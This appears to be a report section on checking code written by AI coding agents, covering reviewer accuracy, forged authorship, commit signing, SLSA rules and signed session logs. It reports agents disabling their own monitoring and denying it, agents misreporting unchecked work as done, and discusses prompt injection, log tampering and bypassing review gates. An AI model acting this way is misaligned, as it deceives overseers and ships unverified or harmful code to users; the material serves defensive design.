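| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

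Claude's review of its own work fixed three solutions and broke three others, for no net change. GPT-5.5's reviews improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse. This suggests that shared blind spots aren't the only factor, because if they were, the outside reviewer should have helped both writers.

These were unintentional mistakes in programming puzzles, so *CyberDual* is a closer match for planted attacks. The two Claude models missed mostly the same cases on one type of attack, but on another, they and GPT-6-Sol missed mostly different ones, so even a second Claude model caught some of what the first had missed. Fewer than 3% of attacks got past every review. Using several capable reviewers, as Monperrus proposes, is therefore a sensible precaution, but a project that blocks a change whenever any reviewer objects will also block every harmless change that any of them wrongly flags.

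None of these experiments covers an agent that acts against its instructions because of something in its training. In that case, a reviewer built on the same model might share the agent's harmful tendency as well as its blind spots, and could approve a flaw it had recognised.

### How a claimed author changes the review

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites studies in which misleading text about a change led AI reviewers to approve or overlook harmful code, and SC Media reports that forged author names have had the same effect. The testers who forged the names had set up the workflow to trust well-known developers, so their demonstration shows the danger of that rule more than a general weakness in the model. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a test on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

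Even without such a rule, the claimed author of a change can affect the verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same code with different descriptions of its author. Most models flagged code less often when the author was described as a senior security engineer than when the author was described as a new junior developer, though some did the opposite. The descriptions changed how often the models flagged code but made them no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

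People react to claimed authorship too. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed human-written code. When part of the code was labeled as AI-generated, the reviewers looked at that part for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements suggested that they did not read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score how many the reviewers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

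Unverified provenance can weaken content review. Anyone can put any name in the author field of a commit, and unless the author signs the commit, nothing ties the name to a person. If a reviewer checks a change less carefully because of the name, one forged name can defeat both the provenance check and the content review.

A project can avoid this by hiding the author's name from the AI reviewer and checking the author's identity separately. The accompanying text is harder to remove, because a reviewer needs to know what a change is supposed to do in order to notice that it does something else. According to *Trusting the Tool*, one study found that separating code from unverifiable comments protected models better than telling them to distrust the comments. The project could show the reviewer the code first and the description afterwards, as a claim to test.

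## Signing and labelling code written by AI agents

To check who wrote a change, separately from what it contains, a project needs a record of authorship that a stranger can't fake just by typing it. Code from AI agents now comes with several kinds of record, which differ mainly in who creates them, and that largely determines what they prove.

| Record | Who creates it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
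| "Co-authored-by" line | Whoever writes the commit message, or their editor | That a person or program added the line |
| "Assisted-by" tag | The submitter or their agent | That an honest submitter used a language model |
| Signed commit | The platform that runs the agent | That the commit came from that platform's agent, unaltered |
| Source provenance | The service that hosts the repository | Who changed a branch, when and under which rules |
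| Signed session record | Software that monitors the agent | Which sessions, models and tools that software linked to the commit |

### Labels that anyone can type

In Git, the version control system behind most of these projects, a commit message can end with a "Co-authored-by" line that credits a second author. Some coding tools add this line to credit themselves. Git doesn't verify this line or the author's name.

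On the evening before the malicious releases, the TanStack attacker used a false name of this kind, "claude", to commit about 30,000 lines of disguised JavaScript to their own copy of the project. Jha, in *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages*, points out that the attacker had made up the e-mail address and that the author was not Anthropic's Claude. Jha doesn't explain the choice of name, but a huge, unreadable commit may look less odd if a coding agent seems to have written it. The label could have misled a reviewer who trusted Claude or someone later investigating the attack.

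Labels can also be wrong when no attacker is involved. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a bug in version 1.117 of the code editor VS Code. The editor credited GitHub's Copilot as co-author for code completions that Copilot had not made, even for developers who had turned AI features off. The next version stopped adding the co-author credit by default.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* tells AI assistants to add a separate tag, "Assisted-by", and forbids them to add "Signed-off-by", which a person uses to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

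The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag originally included the names of the tool and the model, as the documentation for version 7.0 shows. In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the names gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the proposal for comment, and by September at least one kernel developer's copy of the documentation had the shorter form. The shorter tags can't help anyone find the commits a particular model worked on if that model later turns out to be faulty.

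Kernel developers disagree about whether the tag is useful. One networking maintainer reported on the kernel mailing list stripping the tags automatically, and argued that the people who most need to add one, inexperienced developers who trust the model's output, tend to leave it out from shame or because they want full credit. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another maintainer, wants to keep the tag because it signals that a patch needs a different kind of review. The tag can do this for honest contributors, but an attacker would leave it out, and reviewers can learn almost nothing from its absence.

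### A commit signed by the platform

A signature makes the agent's name much harder to forge. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), every commit from that agent now carries a "Verified" mark, which shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Vazquez-Elsayed, in *Signed Agent Commits Prove Authorship, Not Correctness*, explains that GitHub signs on the agent's behalf with its own key. Somebody who only types Copilot's name into the author field can't produce that signature.

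A missing signature is a useful warning only if someone checks for it. Many people don't sign their commits, so an unsigned one stands out only if the project requires everyone to sign. GitHub lets repositories require signed commits. Before April 2026, the Copilot agent couldn't work in repositories with this rule because it couldn't sign its commits.

Vazquez-Elsayed, whose company sells automated code review, warns about projects that require signatures but not reviews. In these projects, the signature rule used to block the agent's commits. Now that the commits are signed, they may reach the main branch without anyone reading them, so better provenance could lead to less content review.

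Copilot's commits also list as co-author the person who gave the agent its task, and they now link to the session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A commit's signature covers its message, so changing the name or the link afterwards would break the signature. The co-author credit is fairly good evidence if GitHub's service, rather than the agent, fills in the name. The link is weaker evidence because it doesn't include a hash of the log, so a reader has to trust GitHub to keep the log unchanged.

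A correct identity also doesn't show that an agent's actions were authorised. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. A more basic problem, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), is that a model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies an agent's identity can't guarantee its behaviour.

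### Whether an agent can be one of two reviewers

SLSA's *Source* defines four levels for how a project manages its source code:

- Level 1 requires version control, so that everyone can refer to an exact state of the code.
- Level 2 requires a lasting history of each branch and source provenance. The hosting service issues this provenance at the time of each change.
- Level 3 requires the hosting service to enforce the project's own rules on protected branches, for example that tests must pass before a merge.
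- Level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch.

Source provenance doesn't depend on the name in the commit. If a maintainer had merged the commit falsely credited to Claude, a hosting service that met SLSA level 2 would have recorded which authenticated account changed the branch. However, SLSA lets the hosting service choose the format of the provenance and doesn't require the provenance to include the model or the session.

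An agent can't be one of the two trusted persons at level 4, because SLSA defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization" to propose and approve changes. The two people can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers. Applied to agents, the rule works out like this:

| Who uploads the change | Who approves it | Meets the two-person rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with its own account | One person | No |
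| An agent with its own account | One person and an AI reviewer | No |
| An agent with its own account | Two people | Yes |
| A developer whose agent wrote the code | An AI reviewer | No |
| A developer whose agent wrote the code | Another person | Yes |

The rule allows the person who gave the agent its task to be one of the two people. In the last row, the developer counts as one of the two for uploading the change, even if they never read it, so the rule may provide only one careful reader. It does cover commits added after the approval, which an agent could easily make, because the two people have to approve the final version.

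The rule lets an organisation exempt what SLSA calls a trusted robot, such as Dependabot, from two-person review when it merges changes. A single person must not be able to influence the robot's identity or code alone. A language-model agent could meet this condition because the definition doesn't mention what the robot reads. But at Cline, a stranger could direct the agent through the title of a bug report without touching its code. An organisation that exempted such an agent would keep its level 4 status but lose most of the protection that two-person review provides.

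### A signed record of the session

The records described so far contain little or nothing about what the agent read and did. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed record of this for any agent. They work at JFrog, which sells the kind of registry that would store the records. Software connected to the agent would produce a record in four steps:

1. It logs each session, including the prompts, the agent's written reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its arguments and results.
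2. When somebody commits the code, it identifies the sessions that edited that code.
3. It uploads their logs to a registry and computes a hash of each one.
4. It signs and uploads a statement that names the commit and lists the hashes.

Kainan and Hershman illustrate the statement with an invented commit that limits how often customers can send orders. These are some of its fields:

| Field | Example | Required |
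|---|---|---|
| Result of the work | Commit bf02510 | Yes |
| Program that ran the agent | Cursor 3.5.33 | Yes |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| Session logs | Three logs, each with its hash | Yes, for code |
| Tools | Read, Write and a tool that lists web routes | No |
| Instructions supplied | Development and architecture guidelines | No |
| Task | Ticket FIN-3678 | No |
| Accountable owner | ada@myorg.com | Yes |
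| Human reviewer | ada@myorg.com | Only if a developer works alongside the agent |

The reviewer is the developer who worked with the agent, so a filled-in reviewer field doesn't show that a second person looked at the code. The statement also has no field for tests, so somebody would normally have to look for a test run among the tool calls in the log. The TODO Group, which brings together companies' open-source offices, describes an experimental tool called OpenFab that addresses both gaps. It runs predefined checks, signs a record only if they pass, and can require approval from several people.

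Before a merge or a release, a separate program called the gate fetches the statement. It checks that an approved signer signed the statement, that the statement refers to this commit, and that the logs still match their hashes. Then it applies the organisation's rules, for example that the model must be on an approved list. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the change. On GitHub, the gate must do this by reporting a failure, because GitHub treats a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied.

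A valid statement shows that the approved signer linked these logs to this commit and that nobody has altered the logs since. Kainan and Hershman state that it doesn't show that the logs are complete or true. The statement is probably most useful when a model or tool turns out to be compromised, because an organisation can then search for every commit that model or tool worked on. The kernel's shortened tag no longer allows this.

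Some rules require judgement, such as a rule that the agent must keep to its task. For these, Kainan and Hershman suggest that another model read the logs and issue its own signed verdict. They describe the design but don't report it in operation, so there are no detection or false alarm rates for the gate or the model that reads the logs.

### Sessions that end without a check

Session records could also expose an anomaly in how an agent worked, such as editing code and handing it back without checking the result. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often this happened in 45 sessions of Copilot's agent in VS Code. All the sessions came from the first author's workstation at Intel, between April and October 2026.

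They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 of these changed code. A program searched those 893 for any check after the last edit, such as a test, a build, a run of the changed script or a look at the page in a browser. It found none in 224 (25.1%).

To correct for the program's mistakes, the first author inspected 30 episodes with each label. The label "unchecked" was right in 25 cases (83.3%) and "checked" in 29 (96.7%). The corrected share adds the episodes that the program rightly called unchecked to those it wrongly called checked:

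0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234, or 23.4%

The 95% interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent's own progress reports were even less reliable. Of 322 to-do items it marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

The result depends on what counts as a check. An early version of the program counted 42.1% of episodes as unchecked because it missed many improvised checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all checks, while running the changed code made up 40.3%. The same person did the work, audited the labels and revised the rules, so the result may not hold for other developers.

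A missing check is very weak evidence of an attack. The program flagged 224 episodes of ordinary work in about five and a half months, or 1.4 a day for one developer. A hijacked agent could also avoid the alarm by running the tests, if its harmful change didn't break them.

A missing check works better as a trigger for an automatic test run than as an alert to a reviewer. The test run uses computer time instead of the reviewer's attention, so a high alarm rate does little harm. It would help most when an agent runs the tests and then makes one more edit.

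### One harmful change, three origins

Suppose an online shop asks its coding agent to limit how often customers can send orders. The resulting change does this, but it also lets any request with a certain hidden code skip the login check. The shop uses an agent whose platform signs its commits, and it keeps signed session records. Three different events could have produced the same lines of code:

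- An impostor who has broken into a developer's account writes the change by hand and puts the agent's name on it.
- The agent looks up a library's documentation on the web, finds a planted instruction to add the hidden code "for monitoring", and follows it.
- The agent adds the hidden code although nothing it read told it to.

| Record | Normal session | Impostor | Misled agent | Agent acting on its own |
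|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author name | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Platform's signature | Valid | **Missing** | Valid | Valid |
| Account that uploaded the commit | Agent's | **Developer's** | Agent's | Agent's |
| Signed session record for this commit | Present | **Missing** | Present | Present |
| Model and program | Usual | **None recorded** | Usual | Usual |
| Material the agent read | Ticket, guidelines, code | **None recorded** | The same, **and a page with planted instructions** | Ticket, guidelines, code |
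| Edits in the log | Order limit | **None recorded** | Order limit, **and login code after reading the page** | Order limit, **and login code for no recorded reason** |

A program can immediately spot the impostor's commit without reading the code, much as it could spot the Cline release by its publisher. But the impostor could instead use the stolen account to give the real agent a harmful task. The signature and session record would then be valid, and the developer would be listed as the owner. Only the prompt would be unusual, and to notice that, somebody would have to compare it with the ticket or ask the developer.

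The misled agent has a normal identity but an unusual log. Its edit to the login code is a better clue than its visit to a web page, because the ticket was about orders and agents read web pages constantly. A rule could flag edits outside the part of the program relevant to the task. Agents that have not been misled also make such edits, for example when a fix in one place breaks something elsewhere, and none of these sources measures how often.

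The planted instruction may also be missing from the cited logs. Kainan and Hershman have the statement list the sessions that edited the committed code. But an agent might read the malicious page in one session and save its advice in a notes file that another session acts on later. Such delays are common. Khan and Kumar K S found 292 cases in which one session read a file that another had written, with a median gap of 8.8 days. An investigator would also need the logs of earlier sessions to trace the instruction to its source.

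When the agent acts on its own, every identity field is normal and only its actions differ. Its written reasoning might explain the edit, but an agent with a harmful aim need not write that aim down. A reviewer also can't tell from the log whether the agent had a harmful aim or made a mistake, such as adding the hidden code to make testing easier and then failing to remove it. Rerunning the agent could give some evidence either way.

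Whether the agent was misled or acted on its own, somebody has to judge the content of the change, the log or both. The 45 sessions in the Intel study produced 102,233 raw log records, or about 2,300 per session, so in practice a model would do most of the reading. A misled agent's log also contains the planted instruction, which could mislead the model reading the log as well.

### Who keeps the log when the agent is the suspect

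An agent that writes its own record can easily falsify it. This is another weakness of the kernel's tag, which the assistant is supposed to add itself. Signing doesn't help if the agent can use the signing key, so Kainan and Hershman keep both the key and the stored logs where the agent's tools can't access them.

This is difficult to guarantee when the agent can run any command on the computer that runs the logging software. The agent might reach a signing key, much as the TanStack attacker's code reached the release workflow's identity, or it might stop the logging software. Keeping the key on a separate machine or with the platform would be safer, and SLSA's level 3 for builds requires this kind of separation.

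The logging software can also miss events. Kainan and Hershman describe two main ways to collect them. The program that runs the agent can report each event, or the agent's calls to its model and tools can pass through a proxy that records them. The proxy doesn't depend on honest reports from the program, but it sees only the calls that go through it. A script the agent has started may keep working without making any such calls. The log needs to include results as well as requests. In the Intel study, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never took effect, and a log of requests alone would have shown them as made.

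Khan and Kumar K S protect their log with a chain of hashes. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that depend on it. Khan and Kumar K S altered one entry in the middle of the log, and their software detected the change. But an agent that could rewrite the whole log could also recompute every hash after the change. To guard against this, the logging software has to send the latest hash regularly to a place the agent can't alter, such as a public log of the kind Sigstore uses.

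Full logs are also risky to keep. Khan and Kumar K S found 1,326 records with text that looked like passwords or access tokens across 16 of the 45 sessions. Their log therefore leaves out all prompts, commands and file contents, and a search of it found no text resembling passwords or tokens. But such a log would not have contained the planted instruction that misled the shop's agent. An organisation that wants to investigate such a case has to store the full logs under tight access controls, though it can safely publish their hashes.

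If a software shop holds the signing key, the signed record protects the shop against its own AI agent, but customers still have to trust the shop. A signature from an outside platform, such as GitHub's on Copilot's commits, gives customers somewhat better evidence because the shop can't produce it alone.

The gate is harder to apply to agents that work under a person's name. Commits that people write themselves have no session record, so an agent could avoid the gate by committing as a developer. Many agents have the credentials to do this. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while the rest run them on shared keys or on people's credentials.

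A project could close this gap by requiring every commit to have either a session record or a signature from a hardware key that a person must touch. An agent could still slip its change into a commit that the developer was about to sign, and the developer would notice only by reading the commit.
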